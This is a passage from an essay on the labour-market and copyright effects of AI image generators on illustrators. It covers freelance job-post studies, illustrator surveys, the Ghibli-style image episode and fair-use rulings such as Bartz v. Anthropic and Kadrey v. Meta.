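Goldberg and Lam could not see customers who stopped using the site and generated their own pictures. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because people pay a stock site for reliable sourcing and clear rights. More recent figures from one large company make their view less certain. In the second quarter of 2026, Shutterstock (2026) reported that revenue from its library had fallen 17 percent in a year. Its subscribers fell from 1,073,000 to 951,000, and paid downloads from 112.6 million to 98.7 million. Shutterstock also sells AI tools,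 so it should have been well placed to benefit if AI pictures had simply expanded the market for stock images.

The company blamed weak recruitment of new customers and did not mention AI as the cause. It had other troubles, including a failed merger with its rival Getty Images and a $35 million settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission over how it sold and cancelled subscriptions. Some customers may also have gone to competitors such as Adobe and Canva. The decline fits with buyers starting to run the generators themselves, but one company's accounts aren't enough to separate that effect from the others.

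Britain's Competition and Markets Authority changed its mind about how far AI pictures compete with stock images while examining the merger of Getty Images and Shutterstock. Its first review found no evidence that AI was an alternative for much of the demand, or was likely to become one in the next few years, according to Capital Brief's *UK competition watchdog raises concerns over Getty Images Shutterstock merger*. Customers worried about authenticity, quality and licensing. By February 2026 the regulator had dropped its objection on stock pictures, citing the growing effect of generative AI as well as strong rivals, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

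The regulator examined whether the merged company could raise its prices, not what photographers earned. But if customers can switch to AI images when stock pictures become more expensive, photographers who sell through the company face the same competition.

The CMA still objected to Getty's merger with Shutterstock over editorial pictures, the kind that the site in Goldberg and Lam's study had closed to AI. It expected the merger to reduce competition for these pictures in Britain, according to *Anticipated Acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), the summary of its final report in May. The CMA would have allowed the merger if Shutterstock had sold its editorial business, but Getty abandoned the merger.

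## Commissioned illustrators and freelancers since 2022

Most illustrators earn their living from commissions rather than from selling ready-made pictures. On the Chinese commission site Mihuashi, spending on anime portraits held up for five months after the NovelAI leak, but that covers only one style over one winter. If generators leave displaced illustrators no other work to move into, commissions should by now have fallen for every kind of visual work, not just some.

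### Fewer jobs on freelance sites

Economists' early studies of the effect on freelancers used websites such as Upwork, where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them, because the posts are dated and list the skills required. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied freelancers on one large site around the AI releases of 2022, comparing occupations whose work the new programs could do with less exposed ones. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which reviews several of these studies, reports that freelancers in artistic occupations lost work and earnings after image generators appeared.

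*From Producing to Validating* (2026), a paper on freelancers' skills, cites research in which experienced, top-rated freelancers in occupations exposed to AI did no better than others, and perhaps worse. Clients may have been paying them for reliably competent work, which a program could now supply for almost nothing. Or busy freelancers may have had more work to lose. The finding is discouraging for illustrators who hope that doing good work will keep them in business. It has less bearing on Palumbo's advice to develop a distinct voice, because ratings measure how satisfied past clients were, not whether someone else could have drawn the same picture.

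Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to posts for more manual work in the eight months after ChatGPT's release. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators arrived. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that the losses included both graphic design and 3D modelling. These are quite different kinds of visual work, so the result fits the artists' argument fairly well.

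Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that demand fell most for short jobs in fields where AI could do the work itself, such as writing and translation. Where AI mainly helped the worker, as in machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. This is compatible with the losses among top-rated freelancers, because skill paid off only in work that AI assisted, and AI can do a good deal of illustration itself.

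### The study that found no effect

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found no significant effect on image work. They sorted 1.6 million job posts from one site, dated September 2021 to August 2023, into clusters by required skills. By a rough count from their tables, they compared about 200 clusters of image work with 165 clusters of other work that language models mostly could not do.

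One test treated July 2022 as the arrival of image generators and stopped in November. Job posts for image work fell only 0.2 percent relative to the other clusters. Another test ran to August 2023 to check whether excitement over ChatGPT had also sent clients to image generators. It showed a 5 percent fall, which could have been due to chance. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggested that image generators were not yet powerful enough to affect a wide range of jobs.

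That was reasonable for 2022. Stable Diffusion came out in late August, so the shorter test gave clients about three months to try it. But the longer test covers much of the period in which Demirci and colleagues found a loss, and the two disagree. The longer test's standard errors are consistent with anything from an 11 percent fall in job posts to a 1 percent rise, which rules out a 17 percent fall. The test is much less precise about total payments for image work, which could have fallen by 23 percent or risen by 12 percent, so it hardly contradicts the lost earnings that Hui, Reshef and Zhou report.

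The regression Liu, Xu and colleagues ran gives every cluster the same weight, which may explain some of the disagreement. Suppose logo design has 1,000 posts a month and loses 30 percent of them, while nine smaller kinds of image work have 50 posts each and lose none. Total posts fall from 1,450 to 1,150, or 21 percent, but the average loss across the ten kinds is only 3 percent, and the regression would give an estimate near that. They also counted any job with a tag related to image output as image work, including jobs where the picture was a minor part. Their result is therefore compatible with heavy losses in a few busy kinds of work, but not with a 17 percent loss spread evenly over all kinds.

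### Moving into programming

The rest of the study excluded image work, but it shows what can happen to an alternative line of work when many freelancers move into it. ChatGPT helped freelancers who were not programmers write code, and many of them started bidding for programming jobs. Those who moved earned more, and most already had high ratings and earned a lot per bid.

But clients were posting fewer programming jobs too. Posts for work in scripting languages such as Python, which are easier to learn, fell by about 17 percent while the number of bids hardly changed, so the average job attracted about 24 percent more bids. This is the same crowding as in the ten niches, except that AI was already doing some of the work in the field people were moving to.

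Yiu and colleagues found that freelancers exposed to AI moved away from their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts, according to a summary in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026). Skills specific to one field held some of them back, which sounds like the situation of an illustrator who has spent ten years learning to draw.

### Illustration, design and video in 2026

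Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI, which sells an image generator, and Upwork, which sells access to freelancers. Both companies would benefit from a finding that generators and freelancers can coexist. But their report contains the best recent figures by type of work. They compared Upwork's job posts in the first half of 2025 with those in the first half of 2026, and sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into the same categories.

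| Kind of work | Share of Upwork posts, early 2025 | Share of Upwork posts, early 2026 | Change in share | Share of ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% | 5.91% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% | 2.30% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.84% | 5.16% | −12% | 0.15% |
| 3D modelling | 1.30% | 1.34% | +3% | 0.14% |
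| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% | 1.02% |
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% | 14.45% |

Illustration lost a ninth of its share in a year, while graphic design lost hardly any and video gained. If a generator that covers every style hurt everyone who makes pictures, graphic design and 3D modelling should have fallen along with illustration. They may have fallen earlier, since Demirci and colleagues found both declining in 2022 and 2023. The one-year figures are also shares rather than counts, and mobile app development grew so fast that it pushed down the share of almost everything else.

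The last column gives some evidence about who operates the image generators. Art and illustration's share of ChatGPT conversations was more than five times illustration's share of jobs posted on Upwork. Graphic design had a larger share on Upwork than on ChatGPT. A single picture is easy to request and judge, whereas a 40-page brochure has to fit a printer's template and a company's rules, and somebody has to be responsible for it. But most of the ChatGPT conversations can't be lost commissions, because the sample includes personal use, and a person who wants a cartoon of the family dog would rarely have hired anyone.

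Web design is a reason for caution about the match between ChatGPT use and lost work. Almost nobody used ChatGPT for it, yet its share of Upwork posts fell as much as illustration's. Clients may have used other AI tools, or the decline may have had other causes. Chin and colleagues had figures for both ChatGPT use and share of posts in 63 categories. In 43 of them, heavy use went with a shrinking share or light use with a growing one.

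Video is the most promising field for illustrators to move into, because freelancers there seem to be operating the generators themselves. Among job posts that asked for AI skills or tools, video production gained share between 2023 and 2025, and some clients wanted AI-generated video together with editing and motion graphics. Video freelancers are therefore in roughly the same position as photographers in the 1850s. But comics also looked like a refuge in 2022, because generators could not draw an object such as a guitar the same way twice. Video editors may also be protected by faults that developers are working to fix.

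None of these sites record the style of a picture, so they can't show whether watercolour has held up better than anime.

### What illustrators report

The Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, surveyed 549 illustrators in 2026, and 46 percent said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI. In 2025 the figure was 32 percent, according to Beijing News (2026), which summarised a report in The Bookseller.

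| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors, January 2024 | 787 writers, translators and illustrators | 26% of the illustrators had lost work to AI |
| Association of Illustrators, early 2025 | Members | 32% had lost work to AI |
| Association of Illustrators, 2026 | 549 illustrators | 46% had lost work to AI |
| Freelance League of Japan, October 2025 | 24,991 creative workers | 12% had lost income to AI in the past year |
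| Nikkei and the Freelance Association, March–April 2026 | About 300 visual creators in Japan | 22% had lost income to AI in the past year, 9% had gained, 49% saw no change |

The British and Japanese figures may differ more than illustrators' experiences in the two countries do. An illustrator who lost one £200 job to AI and replaced it the same week would count in the British 46 percent but not in the Japanese 12 percent. The British figure also includes anyone who has ever lost a job to AI, so it tends to rise over time even if losses slow down. It rose from 32 percent in 2025 to 46 percent in 2026. If the same people answered both times, about one in five of the 68 percent who hadn't lost a job to AI by 2025 had lost one by 2026.

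The respondents were not the same people in both years, though, and they chose to answer. The Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the invitation to the survey, says the results will serve "campaigning and direct conversations with government" and asks readers to pass the link on. It also asks for replies from people whom AI has not affected, but an illustrator who has just lost a client has more reason to spend ten minutes on the survey than one who is busy. If people who had lost work were twice as likely to answer as others, the true share would be about 30 percent instead of 46, and about 19 percent instead of 32 in 2025. The share would still have risen if the bias was similar in both years. People who have already given up illustration are less likely to see the link, which biases the results in the other direction.

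The overall figure of 46 percent also depends on the mix of respondents. Among those who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60 percent had lost work to AI, against 36 percent of the others. About two in five respondents must therefore have been in the marginalised group. If it had been one in five, the same rates in each group would have given a total of 41 percent.

The share of British photographers who said they had lost work to AI rose from 30 percent in September 2024 to 58 percent by February 2025, according to Digital Camera World. Clients probably did not change their habits that much in five months. The government was also consulting on copyright and AI in early 2025, which gave photographers a new reason to respond to the survey. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) covers a later survey, with about 600 replies from an association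 of 3,000 members, and reports that respondents' income had risen by 10 percent despite the lost work.

These surveys are a poor measure of how many illustrators AI has hurt, but good evidence that it has hurt some and of how it did so. About 250 people in the British sample say a client replaced them, and most of them are probably right. Many more can only guess whether AI lost them work, because clients who stop calling rarely explain why. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that in the Nikkei survey, 40 percent of those whose income had fallen blamed clients who had replaced their orders with AI, and 24 percent blamed rivals who used it.

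The Japanese survey had nearly 25,000 respondents, but a large sample does not remove self-selection. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that 88.6 percent of them saw AI as a threat to their livelihood. If worried people were more likely to reply, the 12 percent who had lost income is more likely to be too high than too low, which makes it the most reassuring figure in the table. But it covers many kinds of creative workers, while Nikkei's 22 percent comes from illustrators, designers and other image makers.

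### Which illustrators lose most

Surveys have found losses across illustration. Corrêa de Brito (2026) reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, a Brazilian article on the British survey, that the effects appeared in many branches of the trade, including comics. Of those who knew they had lost work to AI and could put a figure on it, nearly half had lost less than £2,500 over the year, and almost a quarter had lost £10,000 or more.

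The particular jobs that people describe are mostly cheap and simple. The American illustrator Cedric Hohnstadt, in *Is AI Killing Illustration?*, lists event fliers and budget logos and mascots for small businesses. An illustrator in the Nikkei survey mentions generic icons. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer in Bangladesh interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), says a logo that took three to five days now takes AI 15 minutes at most. Teutloff and colleagues found the same for short jobs. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that language models reduced job posts by about 26 percent where budgets were low and 17 percent where they were high.

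The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025*, based on a survey of 1,500 illustrators worldwide, reports that median earnings rose for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain and fell for part-timers. Part-timers probably do more of the small jobs. It also reports that children's publishing remained strong.

This suggests that whether a job goes to an image generator depends more on its price and complexity than on its style. An illustrator who loses a £150 mascot commission gains nothing by learning to draw mascots differently. Illustrators who can adapt do so by moving to bigger jobs with more at stake for the client, but those jobs are scarce and illustrators have always wanted them.

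### The 200,000 lost jobs

In September 2026 the journalist Joseph Politano calculated from official data that the United States had lost more than 200,000 jobs in creative industries in four years, almost 50,000 of them in the past year. Wilkins (2026) attributed the losses to AI in the title of *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, but Politano's analysis shows only that the jobs disappeared. The steepest losses were in graphic design and other digital arts, broadcasting, publishing, film and sound recording, while museums and the performing arts grew.

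Film probably accounts for about half of the total. Employment in film and video production fell by about 104,000, from a peak of 289,000 in October 2022 to 185,200 in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Axios (2026) attributes the decline to the end of the streaming boom, mergers, and production moving abroad. The peak came a month before ChatGPT's release, so a count "since ChatGPT" starts near the top of a boom. Starting from the 1830 total for miniatures at the Royal Academy has the same weakness.

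TheWrap's *Entertainment and Media Layoffs Up 18%* reports that PBS cut 15 percent of its staff after losing federal funding. That leaves perhaps 100,000 losses across design, publishing, broadcasting and other fields, some of which had other causes too. AI could account for a large part of the losses in graphic design, as the evidence on freelancers also suggests, but it can't account for most of the 200,000 lost jobs.

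These are also payroll jobs, so a freelance illustrator who loses every client does not appear in them at all.

Makridis (2026), who studied artists' wages and employment for the Journal of Cultural Economics, thinks creative work is being reorganised, with more versions of everything and possibly longer hours before pay adjusts. Writing for Gallup, he finds no collapse in artistic work so far. He compares the change to photography and to recorded music, which he says created new markets while concerts remained central to artistic life. That was true for concert players, but not for the musicians who accompanied films in cinemas. US statistics on artists usually combine illustrators with actors, musicians and architects, so illustrators could lose a lot without changing the average much.

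More than half of the 549 British illustrators surveyed said their income from illustration had fallen in the past year, and 22 percent said it had fallen by more than half. The association warns in its report against blaming AI for all of the decline, because the economy was weak and clients had been squeezing creative budgets for years. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, one illustrator said that agencies had lost contracts, publications had closed, and magazines had turned to social media posts made too quickly to suit her style.

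### What clients now pay illustrators to do

Illustrators have acquired some new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense, and many dislike them. Crabapple's prediction about cleaning up after AI has come true for many illustrators. In the British survey, 62 percent had received AI pictures from a client as part of a brief, and 36 percent said clients had asked them to copy, alter or redraw one. Some comic artists who had lost work to AI were also hired by clients to redraw or refine its pictures.

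Miniaturists did similar work colouring photographs, and it lasted for decades because photographs stayed monochrome. Redrawing AI pictures pays only while the pictures need it, and generators have improved far faster than photographic chemistry did. Among the British illustrators, 31 percent also reported pressure to accept lower fees and 27 percent to accept shorter deadlines.

On Upwork, fixed-price posts related to AI offered budgets 52 percent higher than other posts in the same category and month, but the larger budgets seem to reflect larger projects rather than better pay for the same time. Hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher for AI-related work, and people hired by the hour for it worked 41 percent more hours. These averages cover every trade on the site, including software. Chin and colleagues also cite earlier Upwork research in which simple jobs running an AI tool became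 more common and paid less, while demand grew for complicated work that included checking and correcting what AI produced.

Some illustrators keep their job title while the work itself changes. SmarterArticles' *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026), an unsigned blog post, retells a Straits Times report about Ain Moses, a 25-year-old Malaysian whom a publisher hired as an illustrator. Her work turned out to be typing prompts and tidying up the results, and about seven million people saw her Instagram post saying so. She then received commissions for a children's book in Seattle and for characters at a Los Angeles theme park, and resigned, a way out that few illustrators can expect.

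Others have left illustration or reduced it. Creative Boom spoke to Tim Easley, who took a full-time design job "because there was so little coming in", Tom Parsons, who became an art teacher, and Rachael Presky, who picked up design work and began moving towards fine art. Three people are too few to generalise from, but two of their moves resemble those of the Washington cinema musicians who left music.

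*Using the Tool That Replaces You* describes 11 Bangladeshi freelancers in design and media. Ten used AI in their work, and six of those ten said it was replacing human work, as did the one who didn't use it.

Beginners may have the most to lose. Greg Ruth feared in 2022 that AI would take the low-paid jobs on which people learn, and Hohnstadt sees this happening. He expects more beginners to compete for the clients who still object to the technology or don't know how to use it. D&AD (2026), a British design and advertising organisation, gathered the views of 197 creative leaders and reports that entry-level jobs are disappearing in agencies as well.

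This kind of loss is hard to see in the surveys, because people who never got a first commission do not belong to a trade association. If illustration is shrinking as miniature painting did in Sussex, with fewer newcomers each decade, the median earnings of full-time illustrators could keep rising for years.

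## Studio Ghibli's style and the courts

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI added an image feature to ChatGPT that could redraw a photograph in a style the user named. Social media soon filled with selfies, family photos and memes in the soft pastel colours of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese studio behind Hayao Miyazaki's animated films. The British illustrators who reported losing work to AI had lost work from paying clients. Most people making Ghibli pictures probably weren't illustrators' clients, and they operated the image generator themselves, so the episode is a good test of the claim about operation.

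Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT had added a million users in an hour, according to Kim and colleagues. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote on 3 April that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million pictures, an average of about five each. Neither said how many of the pictures imitated Ghibli.

Megumi Ishitani, who has directed episodes of the anime series *One Piece*, called the pictures "unauthorized" and said they treated Ghibli "so cheaply". Many people also quoted Miyazaki's remark that AI was "an insult to life itself". 404 Media's *Hayao Miyazaki, Who Said AI Is 'Insult to Life Itself'* traces it to a 2016 documentary, in which he was reacting to a computer-animated figure that dragged itself along by its head. He said he would never want the technology in his own work, but he was not talking about imitations of his style. The studio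 had made no official statement by April 2025. Ishitani's complaint concerns Ghibli's reputation more than its sales, since a Ghibli-style picture is not a substitute for a Ghibli film.

ChatGPT would refuse to imitate a living artist, but OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it allowed "broader studio styles". Miyazaki is alive, and most people could not separate his look from the studio's, so the rule blocked one name for the style and permitted the other. The refusals were also inconsistent. In The Decoder's tests for *ChatGPT restricts Ghibli-style AI image generation, citing copyright concerns*, some Ghibli requests produced a copyright warning and others produced the picture. A rule about names would have helped Greg Rutkowski, whose name had become a popular prompt, but it does nothing for an illustrator whose name few users know.

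### How many pictures replaced a commission

Suppose an illustrator charges $50 to draw a cartoon portrait from a photograph, and a ChatGPT picture costs the user about five cents, a thousandth as much. If the price elasticity of demand, e, were the same at every price, people would have bought 700 million / 1,000^e portraits at $50.

| Elasticity (e) | Pictures people would have bought at $50 | What they would have spent |
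|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 million | $1.1 billion |
| 1 | 700,000 | $35 million |
| 1.9 | 1,400 | $70,000 |

The elasticity of 1.9 is the corrected figure for anime portraits on Mihuashi. No real elasticity stays constant over a thousandfold change in price, so the table shows only a rough range. People surely would not have spent $1.1 billion on custom pictures in nine days, and even $35 million looks high. Almost all the pictures were probably ones that nobody would have paid an illustrator to draw.

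The operation condition therefore held completely here, but the immediate loss to artists was probably small, because customers who run the machine themselves take work from artists only if they would otherwise have hired one. But because customers ran the machine themselves, artists didn't share in the growth. The extra spending on portraits in the 1850s had gone to photographers, while this time the subscriptions went to OpenAI.

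The few pictures that did replace paid work would have taken it from a small group, the people who draw couples and pets from photographs for a living. They may also lose more work later, because someone who wants a cartoon of their parents for an anniversary now knows a free way to get one and may never look up what an illustrator charges. Some of the 700 million pictures were made for shops, adverts and presentations, and these were more likely than the selfies to replace paid work. A survey asking users what they would otherwise have done could narrow the range.

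### Why copyright leaves styles free

Copyright lets the maker of a work stop others from copying it, but anyone may use the work's ideas, methods and style. If copyright covered styles, Seurat could have stopped Pissarro from painting in dots. In 1972 a federal court in Illinois explained the rule with the example of Picasso, who could hold the copyright on his portrait of three women but not on Cubism, so another painter was free to paint three Cubist women.

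The line between style and what copyright protects is not perfectly clear. In 1987 a New York court held that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the world seen from Ninth Avenue, and it treated style as one ingredient of what the law protects. But the poster had also copied particular buildings from the cover. A picture of Ghibli's forest spirit Totoro would raise the same problem because Totoro is a particular character, but a picture of a family with round faces and soft colours would not.

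Leaving styles unprotected by law did artists little harm while imitation was hard work. A painter who had practised for years to match Rutkowski would still need about as long as he does for each picture and couldn't charge much less, so Rutkowski had few imitators. The difficulty of imitation gave artists much of the protection that a legal right would have given them. Generators removed that difficulty, but the law has not changed.

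A right to own a style might make illustrators worse off. Many of them work in styles associated with a games company or an animation studio, and a studio that owned its house style could sue former employees who kept drawing in it. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend that Congress protect artistic style.

### Market dilution

Lawyers for authors and artists have mostly challenged the training of models, where copying is easier to show. A developer has to copy whole works to train a model, and copying without permission is infringement unless the developer has a defence. In the United States that defence is usually fair use, which judges decide by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

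Market dilution is a theory about that last factor: training on copyrighted works harms their market by filling it with competing works, even if none of the competing works copies any of the originals. A style can therefore matter in court even if no one owns it. The illustrator complains that the developer copied her pictures, and she points to the many pictures that look like hers as evidence that the copying did harm.

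The Copyright Office accepted the theory in a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025. It thought the speed and scale of AI output threatened the market for works of the same kind as the training data. For example, thousands of generated romance novels would reduce sales of human-written ones. The Office repeated that copyright does not protect style as such, but said that imitation made possible by training on an artist's works could still damage that artist's market. It admitted that this was "uncharted territory", and courts don't have to follow its reports.

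### Alsup and Chhabria

Two federal judges in San Francisco took opposite views of the theory within two days. Judge William Alsup, in his *Order on Fair Use* of 23 June 2025 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, held that training a language model on books was fair use, but building a library of pirated copies was not. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce an explosion of competing works, and wrote that copyright law is not concerned with that kind of displacement.

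Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered him on 25 June 2025 in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria wrote that teaching children is "not remotely like" building a product with which one person can generate countless competing works. He reasoned that copyright exists to give people an incentive to create, and that a generated romance novel can replace a human one in the market even if it copies no text. Earlier fair-use cases could ignore this kind of competition because they usually compared an original with one later work, which does little harm, whereas a language model can produce millions.

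He expected generated books to hardly touch Agatha Christie's sales, but thought they might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He also thought a model that makes high-quality images at will could "greatly affect the market for such images". By this reasoning, Ghibli, like Christie, would lose little, and the people with a complaint would be lesser-known artists who draw in a similar style.

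Chhabria's argument depends on how many competing works there are and how cheap they are, not on how many styles a generator can imitate. A generator that could draw only anime, as NovelAI's nearly was, could still dilute the market for anime, and the artists' ability to take up watercolour landscapes would be no defence. Someone who finds the no-exit argument unconvincing can therefore still accept the market dilution argument.

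Alsup's comparison has some merit, because copyright has never protected authors from competitors who learned by reading them. Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, calls dilution "ordinary competition", and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep rival romances off the market. Kang (2026) quotes both in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. But a developer makes copies and so needs a fair-use defence, unlike a child who reads a library book. The comparison also leaves out scale, as Chhabria pointed out. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, calls the comparison absurd for the same reason in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*.

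Lawfare raises a different objection, based on the history of new media, that courts are bad at predicting when new works will flood a market and that new forms often enlarge the market for old ones. The warning is fair, but the fair-use factor concerns the market for the copied works. Growth that goes to other sellers, as it did on the stock-image site Goldberg and Lam studied, therefore does not answer the complaint.

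### What an illustrator would have to prove

Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta. The authors had never mentioned dilution in their complaint. According to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025), the judge himself kept raising the possibility of a flooded market at the hearing. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had made no discernible difference to the authors' sales. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) points out that Chhabria's remark that most such training will probably be illegal is dicta, meaning it was not needed to decide the case and does not bind other judges.

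He did list the missing evidence, and illustrators could supply some of it more easily than novelists. He asked whether Llama could write a whole book, while Midjourney can clearly make a finished picture. He asked whether the generated books competed with these authors' books. A stock photographer could show that customers see generated and human-made pictures on the same results page, but a children's illustrator would find it harder to show competition. He also asked about the effect on sales, which Goldberg and Lam measured for one marketplace. The Association of Illustrators' survey would be weaker evidence because its respondents were self-selected.

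The hardest requirement is Chhabria's comparison of today's market with one in which developers still built models but did not train them on copyrighted books. Suppose an illustrator would earn $40,000 a year if there were no generators, $28,000 with the present ones, and $30,000 with generators trained only on public-domain and licensed pictures. She has lost $12,000, but the unlicensed copying caused only $2,000 of it. Chhabria presumed that a language model trained without copyrighted books would lag well behind. That is less certain for image generators, given how well the art-free model in *Opt-In Art* imitated artists from a few examples. Whoever supplies those examples has still copied them, so an illustrator might have a better case against the person who fine-tuned a model on her work than against the company that built it.

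Artists who won in court would usually be paid, but the generators would keep running, because Chhabria expects a developer that loses to buy licences. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books. The same sum shared among a million illustrators would give each $100, less than the price of one cheap logo. In a brief in the case against OpenAI, Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that a market in training licences already exists and that unlicensed training harms it. Chhabria rejected that argument as circular, since any unpaid use can be described as a lost licence fee.

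No appeal court has resolved the disagreement between the two judges. Anthropic settled, and by July 2026 nobody had taken Chhabria's fair-use ruling to an early appeal, according to Contreras (2026). In September the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a company that had trained a legal search tool on a rival's summaries of court decisions. But Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, noted that the tool created no new expression, and called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case". The cases to watch are the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York, which concern text. Outside groups have filed 56 briefs there, and Kang reports that at least 44 of them discuss dilution.

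### The image cases

Neither of the best-known American lawsuits over image generators has produced a ruling on fair use. In *Disney v. Midjourney*, film studios are suing over pictures of their characters, so a win for them would do little for an illustrator who has a style but no famous characters. In September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers all the pictures and video it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

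Midjourney has also asked the court to dismiss the claim that it contributed to its users' copying, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability for what their customers copy. The studios reply, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, that the decision still lets them sue a company that deliberately promotes infringement. Who operates the image generator therefore matters in law as well as in economics. No studio wants to sue 130 million people, and if customers run the generator, the company can argue that they do the copying.

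Defendants also argue that copyright does not protect style. EVOX, which licenses photographs of cars, says that about 104,000 of its pictures were used as training data. In October, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss its claims, arguing among other things that the generated pictures share only a photographic "look" with EVOX's, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). A freelance artist who accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to adapt his art for Sandra Brown's book covers lost the first round in 2026. The judge said he had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his pictures, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. An illustrator who sues over a particular picture, instead of over the training, must also show substantial similarity.

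Courts abroad have ruled both for and against developers. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected most of Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The judge held that the model is not itself an infringing copy, since it does not store the pictures. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) lists a Hamburg appeal ruling that a data-mining exception allowed a non-profit to build a dataset of pictures for training, and a Chinese ruling that generated images of Ultraman, a fictional character like Totoro, infringed copyright.

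The lawsuit closest to the complaints of ordinary illustrators is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which a group of artists filed in January 2023 and which is now against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. It includes trademark claims against Midjourney. Trademark law can sometimes protect the distinctive appearance of a seller's products, which comes closer to protecting a style than copyright does. Judge William Orrick has postponed the main hearing twice in 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The opening expert reports are now due on 8 December 2026 and the hearing is set for 29 September 2027, but the court has not set a trial date.

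## Alex Imas's reply: buyers pay for the person as well as the picture

Since copyright does not protect a style, an artist whose pictures a generator can imitate needs customers who care who made them. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago's business school, expects there to be many. In *Someday we will all be artists*, he grants that an advanced AI might one day produce an album as good as one by Geese, his new favourite band. But after hearing their first track, he immediately looked up everything he could find about the band, and what he learned changed how the music sounded to him. He thinks most people enjoy art this way, so a perfect imitation would not replace the artist.

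### From commodities to human-made goods

In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas defines a commodity as a product whose value lies in the product itself, regardless of who made it. A phone is a commodity because its buyer doesn't know or care who assembled it. He expects AI to make commodities very cheap, which would leave people with more money for everything else.

As people get richer, they don't buy proportionally more of everything. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now, partly because people can only eat so much. Imas relies on a 2021 study by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices.

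He predicts that the extra money will go to what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them, such as nursing, teaching, restaurants and art. The prediction depends on the income elasticity of these goods, which is the percentage rise in spending on them for each one percent rise in income. Suppose a household earning $50,000 spends $500 a year on handmade things, and the income elasticity is 1.5. If the household's income doubles, that spending rises to $500 × 2^1.5, or about $1,414, and grows from 1 to 1.4 percent of income.

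Imas thinks the elasticity is high because people want things partly for the reason that others want them and can't have them, an idea he takes from the French thinker René Girard. Someone can have enough food, but the wish to own what others lack is harder to satisfy. He also points out that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and that the gap is much wider for dining out, entertainment and education.

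Philip Trammell, an economist who has written on the same question, disputed this in the comments under the essay. He wrote that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and that we are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending that goes to them is close to zero. He thinks inventors kept giving people new things to buy, so what rich people buy today is a poor guide to what everyone will buy after AI has added thousands of new products.

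Imas partly anticipates this. He reads the decline of artisans as one stage, in which people bought the cheap commodity while money was tight, and expects them to return to handwork once they can afford it. That fits the families who chose a photograph over a painted miniature in the 1850s. But he doesn't say how rich people have to become first, and an illustrator who has lost half her clients can't wait for incomes to rise fourfold.

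### What Imas infers from the camera

Imas is confident partly because he sees photography as a precedent. He tells the popular version of the history, in which painters responded to the camera with Impressionism and later styles, and concludes that "what people really valued all along was not the reproduction, but the expression".

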